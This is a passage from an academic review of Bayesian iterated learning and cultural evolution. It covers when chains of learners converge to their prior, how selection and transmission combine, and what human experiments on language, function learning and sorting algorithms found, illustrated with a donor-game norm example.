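Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, reviews undirected change of this kind in models of language. Population geneticists call it genetic drift, a confusing name here because the change has no preferred direction and so does not shift the average. In a finite population whose members only copy one another, chance eventually eliminates every variant but one. Populations that start with the same mix can therefore end up with different norms even if no norm has an advantage.

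The loss of variety also limits what the corollary implies for payoffs. When several newcomers happen to learn from the same teacher, they resemble one another more than independent learners would. Some small populations will become almost entirely generous and others almost entirely stingy, while the average share of generous agents stays the same. Because gifts compound in the donor game, the most generous populations would raise average final resources even if norms did not change on average.

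### Tests with people

The theorem is about idealised learners, so whether human chains also end at the prior has to be tested. A good test needs a task for which researchers already know people's prior. Learning how one quantity depends on another is such a task, because earlier experiments had found that people learn the relationship most easily when it is a rising straight line.

In one test, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette formed 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted the height of a vertical bar to go with it. After each of the first 50 trials, the computer showed the correct height. The next 50 trials had no feedback, and the student's answers on them became the correct heights for the next person in the chain. Students did not know that their answers would train anyone else.

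The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships, with eight chains for each. The correct height rose in a straight line with the length of the horizontal bar, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or was random. Of the 32 chains, 28 converged to the rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of these had started with that line, so the 20 that converged to it from the other 24 are more informative. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation.

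The theorem predicts a spread of outcomes, so the three chains that ended at falling lines do not contradict it. If people give falling lines some prior probability, a few chains should be at a falling line at any given time. But two of the three had also begun with one, so they may not have had time to change. The experiment is good evidence that chains move toward what people find easiest to learn, but it had too few chains and generations to show that the final spread matches the prior.

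Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used chains to find a bias that individual learners hardly show. Thirty students at the University of California, Berkeley, learned invented names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times and had two competing names, in a different ratio for each object, from 0:10 to 5:5. The students then chose between the two names ten times per object. On average, they came close to the ratios they had heard, choosing the less common name 3.6, 4.7 and 5.0 times when it had occurred three, four and five times. Only six of the 30 students used only one name for each object.

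Reali and Griffiths then repeated the task with ten chains of five students, using each student's choices as the next one's lessons. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had just one name.

To check that the procedure did not produce this result, they ran another ten chains with coin flips. The first participant in each chain saw nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, because the experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two identical sides. Each participant then predicted ten more flips, and those predictions determined what the next person saw. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split. The same procedure removed variation in names but restored it in coin flips, which fits the idea that the outcome depends on what people expect in each domain.

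In the remaining chain, the first participant predicted ten tails, so the second saw only tails, and the predictions stayed extreme. Reali and Griffiths could account for this with a prior that puts about 5% of its weight on lopsided coins and the rest on coins that are almost exactly fair.

Their model of the naming task explains why a single generation looked unbiased. Learners estimate the probability that a speaker uses the first of the two names, and a single parameter, *a*, determines the shape of their prior over this probability. If *a* is below 1, they expect one name to dominate, and if it is above 1, they expect a mixture. After hearing the first name *x* times out of ten, a learner's average estimate is (*x* + *a*) / (10 + 2*a*). For a name heard three times, this is 0.30 if *a* is 0.1 and 0.33 if *a* is 1, so learners with quite different priors give nearly the same answers.

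The value that best fitted the chains was 0.026. Reali and Griffiths describe this as a weak bias with strong effects, but it is weak only in that ten examples overwhelm it. Before hearing any names, learners with this prior would expect about 93% of objects to get the same name ten times out of ten. A chain of samplers does not amplify a prior. This prior was already strong, but the starting ratios hid it until their influence faded over the generations.

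The model is less successful as a test of how people learn. Reali and Griffiths estimated the prior from the same chains that the model was meant to explain, so the fit is not independent evidence for the theorem. Samplers fitted the choices better than maximisers, which Reali and Griffiths modelled as learners who always adopt the average of their posterior. However, the students settled on single names faster than either model predicts. Under the fitted sampling model, at least 45% of the objects that began with a 5:5 ratio should still have had two names after four generations, but none did.

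One possible reason is that the students had different priors, whereas the theorem requires all learners to share the same one. A fifth of the students in the first experiment used one name for every object, and a single such student would make a whole chain regular, leaving later students little variation to reproduce.

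## When the chain does not end at the prior

Learners with different priors break only one of the theorem's conditions. When other conditions fail, the chain may end somewhere other than the prior, and sometimes its starting point permanently affects the outcome. The two-norm example can illustrate most of these cases. Generous players make a high donation 80% of the time and stingy players do so 20% of the time. Samplers with a prior of 0.3 for the generous norm end up 30% generous.

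### Picking the most probable norm

A maximiser adopts the norm with the highest posterior probability, which seems more sensible than sampling if the aim is to learn the teacher's norm. Once the two-norm chain has settled, samplers match their teachers about 71% of the time, whereas maximisers with the same prior would match them 80% of the time.

With a prior of 0.3, one high donation raises the probability of the generous norm to 0.63, and one low donation reduces it to 0.10. A maximiser therefore becomes generous after any high donation and stingy after any low one. Newcomers keep their teacher's norm 80% of the time, whichever norm it is, so the chain ends up evenly divided between the two. The same happens with any prior between 0.2 and 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, even a high donation raises the probability only to 0.31, so every newcomer becomes stingy and the generous norm disappears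 in one generation.

The number of donations, which doesn't affect where samplers end up, now makes a large difference:

| Donations each newcomer sees | Samplers, prior 0.3 | Maximisers, prior 0.49 | Maximisers, prior 0.3 | Maximisers, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% generous | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

One high and one low donation cancel out, leaving the posterior equal to the prior, so even a learner with a prior of 0.49 becomes stingy. A newcomer becomes generous only after two high donations, and the chain ends up 10% generous. Priors of 0.3 and 0.1 lead to the same result, so the strength of the learners' bias can no longer be inferred from the outcome.

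Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found both effects in a model with three hypotheses, with priors of 70%, 20% and 10%. When maximisers saw one observation each, all three hypotheses became equally common, as if there had been no prior. When they saw two, the shares were about 83%, 15% and 3%, which exaggerates the prior.

### Weak biases and strong universals

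The results for maximisers reopened an old argument about why languages resemble one another. Nativists hold that people are born with a language faculty that strongly constrains which languages they can learn. Other researchers, including a group at Edinburgh, had argued from simulations that much of the structure of language comes from transmission. A rule can survive the bottleneck if the learner hears one instance of it, but an exception survives only if the learner hears that exception.

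The theorem seemed to favour the nativists, because if languages end up mirroring the learners' prior regardless of the bottleneck, strong universals must reflect equally strong biases. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, replied that transmission can magnify weak biases. Their argument depends on learners being maximisers.

An earlier conference paper with almost the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths's *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, illustrates this with a toy language that has four meanings and four ways of expressing each. Of the 256 possible languages, four are fully regular, meaning they express every meaning in the same way. Learners slightly prefer regularity. They consider each fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as one that expresses every meaning differently, but the four regular languages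 together have only about 2% of the prior probability. Samplers would therefore use one of them about 2% of the time. Maximisers end up with a fully regular language 58% of the time if they hear ten examples and 84% of the time if they hear three.

Dowman and colleagues also found that irregular forms survive best for the most frequent meanings, because learners hear those forms often enough to learn them. The same pattern occurs in English, where the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses.

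If weak biases are enough to produce strong universals, linguists cannot infer strong innate constraints from those universals. And when a weak bias and a strong one produce much the same languages, there is little natural selection for the strong one.

However, the result still requires a bias. With a uniform prior, Dowman and colleagues find no preference for regular languages, and they conclude that learners cannot be blank slates. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, argues that the size of the bottleneck affects the outcome of such simulations as well as the learning algorithm does. He is replying to the sceptical view that the structure is built into the algorithm and that culture only carries it from the individual to the language.

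In *Restrictiveness matters*, Adger (2017) accepts much of Kirby's model and considers it consistent with generative grammar, the research tradition most closely associated with nativism. He argues that the model still needs specific cognitive constraints to account for the languages people speak. A general preference for regularity may explain why languages have rules, but not why they have the particular kinds they do. This objection would apply even if every learner were a maximiser.

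It also remains unclear whether people are maximisers. Kirby says in the lecture slides *Simulating Language 8* that culture has this much effect "if (and only if)" learners pick the best hypothesis. Reali and Griffiths found that a sampling model fitted their naming data better than a maximising one, although neither fitted well. When Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment on the relationship between two bars in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, some participants mixed answers from different rules. This looks like sampling, but Ferdinand and Zuidema note that participants may have been choosing only among the few rules they found most probable.

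### Several teachers

Samplers can also amplify a weak bias if they learn from several people. Griffiths and Kalish had extended their theorem to large populations in which each newcomer learned from a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, kept the samplers and the large population but let each utterance a newcomer heard come from a different speaker. Newcomers still had to choose one of two grammars.

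In Smith's main example, the first grammar has a prior of 0.6, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and newcomers hear three utterances. If each newcomer learns from one teacher, 60% of the population ends up using the first grammar. With several teachers, almost everyone ends up using the same grammar, which is the first if more than about 45% of the population uses it at the start and the second otherwise.

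The strength of the bias again matters little. When both grammars start out equally common and newcomers hear three utterances, a prior of 0.51 for the first grammar gives it a final share of 97.8%, and a prior of 0.9 gives it 99.3%. Hearing more utterances increases the dominant grammar's share, whereas in the maximiser model of Dowman and colleagues it weakened the exaggeration of the bias.

A modified two-norm example shows why this happens. Suppose newcomers give the generous norm a prior of 0.3 and see ten donations, each from a different player, but assume that all ten players hold the same norm. If seven donations are high, the evidence favours the generous norm by a factor of 4⁴, or 256, and the newcomer becomes generous with 99% probability. But a population in which only 83% of players are generous would produce seven high donations out of ten on average. Newcomers treat a mixed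 sample as near-certain evidence for the majority norm, so a sufficiently large majority grows.

In this example, a population settles at about 92% generous if it starts above about 68%, and at about 2% if it starts below that. If all ten donations came from a single teacher, the population would eventually be 30% generous wherever it started.

Even when newcomers learn from several teachers, the population's starting point doesn't always affect the outcome. If newcomers see only three donations, each from a different player, the population ends up about 22% generous wherever it started. Donations in this example are noisier than utterances in Smith's, and three of them rarely make a newcomer confident enough to sustain a majority that goes against the prior.

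Smith found that in a model with 27 grammars, the final shares did not even preserve the order of the learners' preferences. Some grammars with a high or intermediate prior ended up less common than grammars with the lowest prior, because similar grammars outcompeted them.

These newcomers mistakenly treat data from a mixed population as if it came from one source. Smith expected that the original result might return if learners knew their teachers could differ. *Iterated learning of multiple languages from multiple teachers* (Burkett and Griffiths, 2010) tested this with learners who could acquire several languages at once. If the learners expected strongly enough that the people around them spoke different languages, the outcome again reflected their biases, as it does in a simple chain.

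This answers Smith only for learners with that expectation. A later master's thesis (abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) found that the outcome still depended on how much linguistic variety learners expected, even in more realistic versions of the model. Its simulations of learners who inferred the right amount of variety for themselves were inconclusive.

Even a population of two samplers can fail to converge to the prior, because their pooled data may match none of the hypotheses they consider. A modeller could give the learners better hypotheses, but Ferdinand and Zuidema argue that if the model is meant to describe how people actually learn, the learners' mistaken assumptions are part of their bias too, and convergence to the prior is the exception.

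### Learners who differ

Ferdinand and Zuidema studied mixed populations of samplers who had different priors and pooled their data. These populations ended at the average of the points each kind of learner would reach in a population of its own, and those points may differ from the learners' priors. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in general, neither this average nor the average of the priors reliably predicts where a chain ends.

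In the first simulation, learners hear ten sentences and estimate how often speakers follow a grammatical rule. Half of the learners have a strong prior against the rule and expect 9% of sentences to follow it. The other half have a weak prior in its favour and expect 67%. The average expectation is 38%, but the chain settles at 27%.

The strength of each prior explains the gap. The strong prior carries as much weight as 11 example sentences, and the weak one carries as much as three. After hearing ten sentences, a learner with the strong prior gives it 11/21 of the weight, or 52%, while a learner with the weak prior gives it 3/13, or 23%. The end point is an average of the two expectations in those proportions:

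(0.52 × 9% + 0.23 × 67%) / (0.52 + 0.23) ≈ 27%

In the mixed chain, each strongly biased learner has more than twice the influence of a weakly biased one. The weakly biased learners adapt to what they hear and follow the rule only 36% of the time. The strongly biased learners adapt less, and the share of the time they follow the rule rises from 9% to 17.5%.

The same thing happens in the two-norm example. If half the newcomers have a prior of 0.6 for the generous norm and half have a prior of 0.01, a chain in which each newcomer sees one donation ends up about 25% generous, below the average prior of 30.5%.

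Learners can also differ in how much they trust their teachers. Navarro and colleagues simulate jurors who vote one after another, each seeing the previous vote. Some jurors ignore it and favour the plaintiff 40% of the time. Others start with a 60% probability that the evidence favours the plaintiff, but treat the previous vote as highly reliable. In a jury split evenly between the two types, support for the plaintiff settles at 43%, close to the preference of the jurors who ignore the previous vote.

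Juries made up only of trusting jurors also don't end at their prior, and vote for the plaintiff about 67% of the time. All the jurors heard the same trial, so a previous vote contains no new evidence, but trusting jurors treat it as if it does. This violates the theorem's assumption that learners are right about how the data arise.

A mistake of this kind can also weaken a bias. In the two-norm example with one donation, suppose newcomers believe players follow their norm 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The chain then ends up 41% generous instead of 30%, because each newcomer gives too much weight to the donation they saw.

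Variation among learners is a serious problem for experimenters who want to use iterated learning to measure people's priors. In the longer journal version, which adds an experiment with people, Navarro and colleagues conclude that the method is untenable when individual differences are large. The chain may settle on a stable result that no participant favours, and experimenters could not tell from that result alone that the participants differed.

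### Evidence from outside the chain

Learners usually see more than their teachers produce. People learn words while looking at the objects the words describe, and may infer from those objects how to group them. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) models learners who treat the things people talk about as evidence about the language.

Suppose that every newcomer in the two-norm example first sees the same outside evidence, which favours the generous norm by four to one. The evidence raises the probability they give that norm from 0.3 to 0.63 before they see any donation. The chain converges to 63% generous, as if 0.63 had been the prior.

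When learners see different evidence, Perfors and Navarro find that the chain approximately converges to the average posterior that the outside evidence alone would produce:

π(*h*) ≈ Σ_*x* P(*h* | *x*) × Q(*x*)

Here, π(*h*) is the long-run share of hypothesis *h*, *x* is the set of things a learner observes, and Q(*x*) is how often the world produces that set. The approximation requires each learner's observations to be fairly representative of the world. If learners observe nothing outside the chain, the formula gives the prior again.

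Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and brightness. The squares formed distinct groups of small and large squares in one condition, distinct groups of dark and light squares in another, and no clear groups in a third. The first participant in each chain learned a random word for every square, and each later participant learned from the previous one's answers.

After 20 participants, the words mostly separated small squares from large ones in the first condition and dark squares from light ones in the second. The final languages scored about 0.70 for agreement with the grouping built into their own condition and less than 0.1 for agreement with the other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the condition without clear groups, the languages matched neither grouping.

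The effect is large, but each condition had only two chains, and Perfors and Navarro call the results preliminary. Participants within a condition also saw squares from the same set, so the result can also be read as showing that the squares changed the prior they all shared. Perfors and Navarro reject this reading for learners in general, because the theorem requires a shared prior and people rarely observe exactly the same things. Under either reading, an experimenter who ignored the squares would mistake the result for a universal preference.

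### Lessons that grow longer

In a chain of samplers, longer lessons only delay convergence to the prior, provided their length stays fixed. Each newcomer still has some chance of learning the wrong norm, and after enough generations these errors remove the influence of the starting norm.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain can preserve its first norm indefinitely if the number of examples per generation keeps growing. For a finite set of hypotheses, growth as slow as the logarithm of the generation number is enough. The chance of an error then falls so quickly that its sum over infinitely many generations is small.

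Their formula gives the number of examples that guarantees this for generation *t*:

*mₜ* = (4 / *D*²) × ln(*nt* / *εp*)

Here, *n* is the number of hypotheses, *p* is the prior of the one to preserve, and *ε* is the acceptable risk of losing it. *D* measures how easily examples distinguish that hypothesis from its closest rival. In the two-norm example, *D*² is 0.36. For every newcomer to be at least 90% likely to be generous despite a prior of 0.3, the formula gives a lesson of 47 donations for the first newcomer, 73 for the tenth, 98 for the hundredth and 124 for the thousandth. These lengths are sufficient, but shorter lessons might also work.

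Norms that vary continuously, such as the exact fraction to give, are harder to preserve because a learner can always be slightly wrong. Chazelle and Wang's guarantee for a simple model of this kind requires the length of lessons to grow slightly faster than linearly with the generation number. If each learner instead picks a teacher at random from all earlier generations, growth slightly faster than logarithmic is enough, because some learners will hear from teachers close to the original source.

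When the starting population is mixed, growing lessons can keep learners within the set of norms that were common at the start, but Chazelle and Wang note that this does not guarantee that those norms keep their original proportions.

| Assumption broken | Effect on the end point | Effect on dependence on the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learners maximise instead of sampling | Can flatten or exaggerate the prior, depending on how much data learners see | None if every norm remains reachable |
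| Learners have several teachers but assume a single norm | One norm can take over | Can become decisive if learners see enough data |
| Learners have several teachers and strongly expect them to differ | Reflects the prior again | Largely disappears |
| Learners have different priors | Stubborn learners count for more than others | None if every norm remains reachable |
| Learners misjudge how the data arise | Can exaggerate or weaken the prior | None if every norm remains reachable |
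| The outside world also provides evidence | Moves toward what that evidence supports | None if every norm remains reachable |
| Lessons grow longer each generation | Can stay at the inherited norm | Can last indefinitely |

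## What selection by payoff adds to a chain

In all the chains considered so far, a learner's earnings did not affect whether others learned from it. In the donor game, only the richer half of each generation passes on its strategies. A norm's future therefore depends on how often its holders earn enough to pass on their strategies, as well as on how newcomers interpret them.

### The replicator-mutator equation

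Biologists use the replicator-mutator equation for populations in which some types leave more offspring than others and offspring sometimes differ in type from their parents. Griffiths and Kalish apply it to learners, in a form that Nowak and others had used to study languages:

d*p*(*i*)/d*t* = Σ_*j* *f*(*j*) × Q(*i* | *j*) × *p*(*j*) − φ × *p*(*i*)

Here, *p*(*i*) is the share of the population that holds hypothesis *i*, and d*p*(*i*)/d*t* is its rate of change. Q(*i* | *j*) is, as before, the probability that a newcomer adopts *i* after learning from a teacher who holds *j*. The fitness of hypothesis *j* is *f*(*j*), and φ is the average fitness in the population, Σ_*k* *f*(*k*) × *p*(*k*). Subtracting φ × *p*(*i*) keeps the shares adding up to one.

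In biology, fitness is the average number of offspring. For culture, Xu and colleagues interpret it as how likely newcomers are to choose someone as their teacher, and errors and biases in learning correspond to mutation. If every hypothesis has the same fitness, the equation describes a neutral population, and the distribution of hypotheses among samplers who each learn from one teacher converges to their prior. Fitness and biased learning can both give change a direction. In the work of Nowak and his colleagues, only fitness could, because they assumed that learning errors favoured no particular language.

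The two-norm example, in which learners have a prior of 0.3 for the generous norm, shows how the two combine. Suppose that a newcomer is now twice as likely to learn from any given generous player as from any given stingy one. If *p* is the generous share in one generation, the share in the next is:

*p*′ = [2 × Q(generous | generous) × *p* + Q(generous | stingy) × (1 − *p*)] / (1 + *p*)

The denominator is the average fitness, 2*p* + (1 − *p*). When newcomers see one donation, the two probabilities are 0.525 and 0.204, and the generous share settles at 38% instead of 30%. The table gives the long-run share for this and other cases, including the reverse case, where newcomers prefer stingy teachers.

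| Donations each newcomer sees | No preference among teachers | Generous players teach twice as often | Stingy players teach twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 57% | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 93% | 3% |

The width of the bottleneck affects only how fast samplers reach their prior when there is no selection, but selection makes it affect where they end up too. Preferring generous teachers has little effect if newcomers can't tell how those teachers behaved. After seeing one donation, 48% of newcomers with a generous teacher become stingy, so each generation undoes most of the effect of selection. The share falls to 4% after ten donations.

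We can therefore no longer infer the prior from the end point. A population that settles at 57% generous could consist of learners with a prior of 0.57 and no selection, or of learners with a prior of 0.3 who see three donations and prefer generous teachers.

### The Price equation

To see how much of a change comes from selection and how much from learning, we can use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, apply it to ideas passed from person to person:

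*w̄* Δ*x̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *xᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*xᵢ*)

The trait of individual *i* is *xᵢ*, such as the fraction of its resources that an agent gives away. The average trait is *x̄*, and Δ*x̄* is its change over one generation. The weight *wᵢ* is the number of newcomers who learn from individual *i*, and *w̄* is the average weight. Δ*xᵢ* is the difference between *i*'s trait and the average trait of the newcomers it taught.

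The selection term, Cov(*wᵢ*, *xᵢ*), is the covariance between teaching and the trait. It is positive if individuals with high values of the trait teach more newcomers. The transmission term, E(*wᵢ* Δ*xᵢ*), is the average change in the trait from teacher to learner, with more weight given to teachers who have more learners. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any trait, however badly newcomers copy it, but it does not explain why some individuals teach more or why newcomers alter what they learn.

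For the two norms, let *x* be 1 for a generous player and 0 for a stingy one. The population starts at its prior, 30% generous, and generous players teach twice as often as stingy ones. The average weight is 1.3 and its covariance with *x* is 0.21, so selection by itself would raise the generous share by 0.21 / 1.3, or 16.2 percentage points, however many donations newcomers see. If they see one, transmission lowers the share by 11.0 points, leaving a gain of 5.2. The loss from transmission is only 5.9 points if they see three donations and 0.9 if they see ten.

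After the one-donation population has settled at 38%, selection still adds 17.1 points each generation and transmission removes the same amount. A population that has stopped changing may therefore still be under strong selection.

The transmission term also depends on who the teachers are. In a population that is 30% generous, with no selection, the term is zero. With selection, it is −11.0 points for the same learners, because their teachers are now more generous than the prior. If newcomers preferred stingy teachers, the term would be positive. A drop in generosity between teachers and newcomers therefore shows only that the learners are less generous than those particular teachers, not that they lean toward stinginess in general.

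The selection term is zero if everyone holds the same norm, because there is no variation to select from. Learning can still introduce generosity into an entirely stingy population. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) similarly distinguish selective copying, which needs existing variation, from people changing what they copy, which doesn't. In an example they cite, prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, which archaeologists attributed to hunters copying successful hunters. Arrowheads from California varied widely, which archaeologists attributed to makers adjusting their own designs by trial and error.

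### When the richest are the least generous

The example so far has assumed that generous players teach more often. In a donation game, that would depend on whether they earn more than other players.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, as in the earlier donation game, a player who always refuses finishes on average 1 ahead of a player who always gives, however many others give. Each gift still raises the population's total payoff, because the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

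If newcomers learn from the richest players, they learn from refusers, as in the last column of the table. More informative lessons lower generosity, from 25% when newcomers see one donation to 17% when they see three and 3% when they see ten. In this case, the learners' errors keep some generosity in the population.

Letting only the richest half survive can be a stronger form of selection than doubling their chance of teaching. Suppose the richer half of the population survives with its norms unchanged, and each newcomer watches one donation by a randomly chosen survivor. With a prior of 0.3, the population settles at 76% generous if the generous agents are always the richest, and at 10% if the stingy agents always are. In a real game, luck also affects who finishes in the top half, which weakens selection in either direction.

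If the players with the generous norm give only to partners who gave last time, refusing no longer always earns more. A player who refuses still saves 1, but loses 2 whenever the next donor is generous. Refusers therefore earn more when fewer than half the players are generous, and generous players earn more when over half are.

An example can show how far this can drive two populations apart. Generous and stingy players each teach twice as often when their own type is in the majority. One population starts at a prior of 0.3 for the generous norm and the other at 0.7.

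| Donations each newcomer sees | Learners with a prior of 0.3 | Learners with a prior of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no selection | 30% generous | 70% generous |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% |

Selection by payoff widens the gap between the two groups of learners here from 40 percentage points to as much as 94. The priors determine which side of the threshold each population starts on, and selection then increases the difference between them. A large gap between two populations could therefore originate in their priors even if payoffs account for most of its size.

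The starting point can also affect where a population settles. With three donations, a population of learners with a prior of 0.3 settles at 17% if it begins there, but at 57% if it begins with a generous majority. With one donation, it settles at 25% from any start, because learning errors soon destroy the generous majority.

### Selection between populations

A norm that loses within every population can still spread if generous populations, being richer, train more newcomers. The Price equation covers this case too. Henrich and Boyd give its form for a population divided into groups:

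*w̄* Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w̄ⱼ*, *x̄ⱼ*) + E(*w̄ⱼ* Δ*x̄ⱼ*)

The terms are now averages for each group *j*. The covariance measures selection between groups, and the second term is the average change within groups, which also has a selection part and a transmission part.

Suppose two populations are the same size, and each player either always gives or always refuses. Givers make up 90% of the first population and 10% of the second. Newcomers copy their trainers perfectly, and the number of newcomers each player trains is one plus the player's net payoff. Refusers earn more than givers in both populations and so train more newcomers each, which lowers the share of givers from 90% to 85% in the first and from 10% to 2% in the second. But the first population trains 19 newcomers for every 11 in the second, so the share of givers across both rises from 50% to 55%. Selection between the populations raises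 this share by 10.7 percentage points, which more than offsets the 6.0 points lost to selection within them.

The gain doesn't last if the populations stay separate, because refusers keep spreading in the generous population until it is no longer generous. Selection between populations can sustain a norm that lowers its followers' payoffs only if something keeps the populations different, such as learners who adopt the local majority's norm or new groups that copy successful ones.

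Vallinder and Hughes's experiment had no selection between populations. Each population ran separately and trained six newcomers per generation, whether it was rich or poor. A cooperative norm could spread only if it helped the agents who held it outrank others in their own population, or if newcomers were inclined to adopt it.

### Attractors

Researchers on cultural evolution have argued for decades about whether selection or learners' inclinations matter more. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues hold that people usually reconstruct ideas from partial evidence rather than copy them. These reconstructions tend toward forms, called attractors, that people find easy to remember or think about. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who takes notes from a lecturer and silently corrects a spelling mistake.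 The student reconstructs the word with its usual spelling, whereas faithful copying would have preserved the mistake.

On Sperber's view, a tradition can be stable even if nobody transmits it accurately, because everyone makes similar changes. He concluded that transmission is too inaccurate for selection to work on culture as it works on genes.

Henrich and Boyd accept much of this picture for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusion follows. In their first model, each person has a belief about the moon, represented by a number between 0 and 1. A person at 0 believes the moon is a conscious being with moods and intentions, and a person at 1 believes it is a big rock. Mixed views are hard to hold, so learners end up closer to 0 than their teacher if the teacher is below 0.6, and closer to 1 if the teacher is above 0.6. Their simulation has 200 people, and each learner moves half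 the distance from the teacher's number to 0 or 1. People nearer to 1 are up to 5% more likely to be chosen as teachers.

At first, attraction dominates, and within a few generations almost everyone is close to 0 or 1. After that, nobody crosses from one side to the other, so only selection can change the size of the two camps, and eventually the whole population believes in the rock. With an advantage of 5%, this camp grows from 40% to 99% in about 100 generations. Henrich and Boyd add that chance can reverse the outcome, especially in small populations or when selection is very weak.

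Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. If people only tend toward an attractor, some will cross to the other side, and both attraction and selection will affect the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a further objection, that the model puts the belief favoured by selection exactly at an attractor. If people with mixed views were the preferred teachers, the population would still end up at an attractor, and selection would determine only which one.

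The two-norm example supports the first of these objections. Its learners are attracted to two norms but sometimes adopt the one their teacher did not hold. If generous players have Henrich and Boyd's 5% advantage, the long-run generous share is 30.5% when newcomers see one donation and 51% when they see ten. It would be 100% in a model where learners never switched norms. The disagreement is thus largely about how often learners switch relative to how strongly success affects who teaches, which experimenters can measure.

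Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber later widened the idea of attraction to include selection as a special case. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction then means any directional change in culture, which researchers were already studying as cultural evolution. They prefer to reserve the word for change that comes from people transforming what they learn.

They also point out that the answer can depend on how finely one describes a tradition. Someone who retells Cinderella reconstructs most of the sentences but preserves the plot. Newcomers to the donor game could likewise keep a rule such as "match what your partner gave" while rewriting every number in their strategy.

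### Can inaccurate copying accumulate improvements?

Sperber's doubts about accuracy bear on whether good ideas last, as well as on which attractor a population ends up at. If each newcomer learns inaccurately, good ideas might disappear as fast as they arise. Henrich and Boyd offer two models in which good ideas persist despite inaccurate learning.

In one of Henrich and Boyd's models, newcomers misread each teacher's belief 20% of the time, but they observe ten teachers and adopt the belief that seems most common. When everyone holds the same belief, only about 2% of newcomers get it wrong. Copying the majority also helps two populations that start with different beliefs stay different, much as pooling evidence from several teachers did for Smith's Bayesian learners. When more successful people also teach more often, the more successful belief spreads despite the errors.

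The other model concerns a skill that varies continuously, such as making arrows. All *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few surpass their teacher by luck. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

Δ*z̄* = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here, *z̄* is the average skill and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. A systematic bias toward worse results, α, lowers the average. Random variation, β, raises it because the next generation copies the best result, which tends to be better when there is more variation or there are more learners. With 12 learners, the number of agents in each donor-game population, average skill improves as long as α is less than about three times β. If α is five times β, improvement requires more than 83 learners.

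In this model, everybody copies the single best performer, and one person's skill takes nothing from anyone else. The condition that skill takes nothing from others matters more for the donor game, because an agent there can finish first by giving less than its partners. Copying the top earner would then spread skill at earning, which may include free riding.

### Experiments with people

Acerbi and Mesoudi found only one study that compared selection and transformation directly. Eriksson and Coultas passed stories containing more and less disgusting material down chains of participants. When participants had to retell the stories from memory, the disgusting parts survived better. In a second experiment, participants could not alter a story but chose whether to read it and whether to pass it on, and again the disgusting material did better. Selection seems to have had the larger effect, since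 the least disgusting material vanished from those chains while some of it survived the retelling.

In that experiment, selection and transformation favoured the same content. They can also conflict, as in the arrowhead experiment by Thompson and Griffiths, where participants' biases kept chains from reaching the best-scoring design. How much selection can counteract a bias then depends on what each generation passes to the next.

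Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied when knowledge accumulates over generations without slipping back, which is the "ratchet" of the title. They used Bayesian models and experiments in which people learned how one quantity depends on another. They varied whether learners saw evidence of their own and what they received from the previous learner. In both the models and the experiments, knowledge could accumulate when learners could tell their successors how plausible the different hypotheses were, but it did not accumulate when learners only observed what others did.

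In the two-norm example, suppose that every newcomer sees a fresh piece of outside evidence that favours the generous norm by four to one. If newcomers also watch their teacher's donations, the chain settles at 63% generous, as it did when the example first included outside evidence, because each teacher adopts one norm and newcomers can't tell from the donations how sure the teacher was. If teachers instead pass on their posterior, and newcomers use it as their prior, the evidence accumulates. The probability of the generous norm rises to 63% for the first learner, 87% for the second and 96% for the third.

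Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the claim that a ratchet requires people to communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. She agrees that such communication speeds up accumulation, but argues that if accumulation required it, we could not explain how people acquired the ability to communicate those beliefs. She also points to Kirby's early simulations of iterated learning, in which structure accumulated among learners without that ability. The newcomers in the donor game fall somewhere in between, since they read each survivor's strategy and final score but not how confident the survivor was in that strategy.

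Choosing good teachers is another way to preserve knowledge that is hard to acquire. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, with 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and the two images swapped places if they were out of order. Participants earned more if they needed fewer comparisons, but efficient procedures are hard to discover and to explain.

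Some participants discovered sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. Complex algorithms were rare. They tended to persist in populations whose members could choose whom to learn from, and often died out in populations without that choice. We would expect a chain with no selection to lose them, since few learners discover such an algorithm on their own and a partial lesson is easy to misunderstand.

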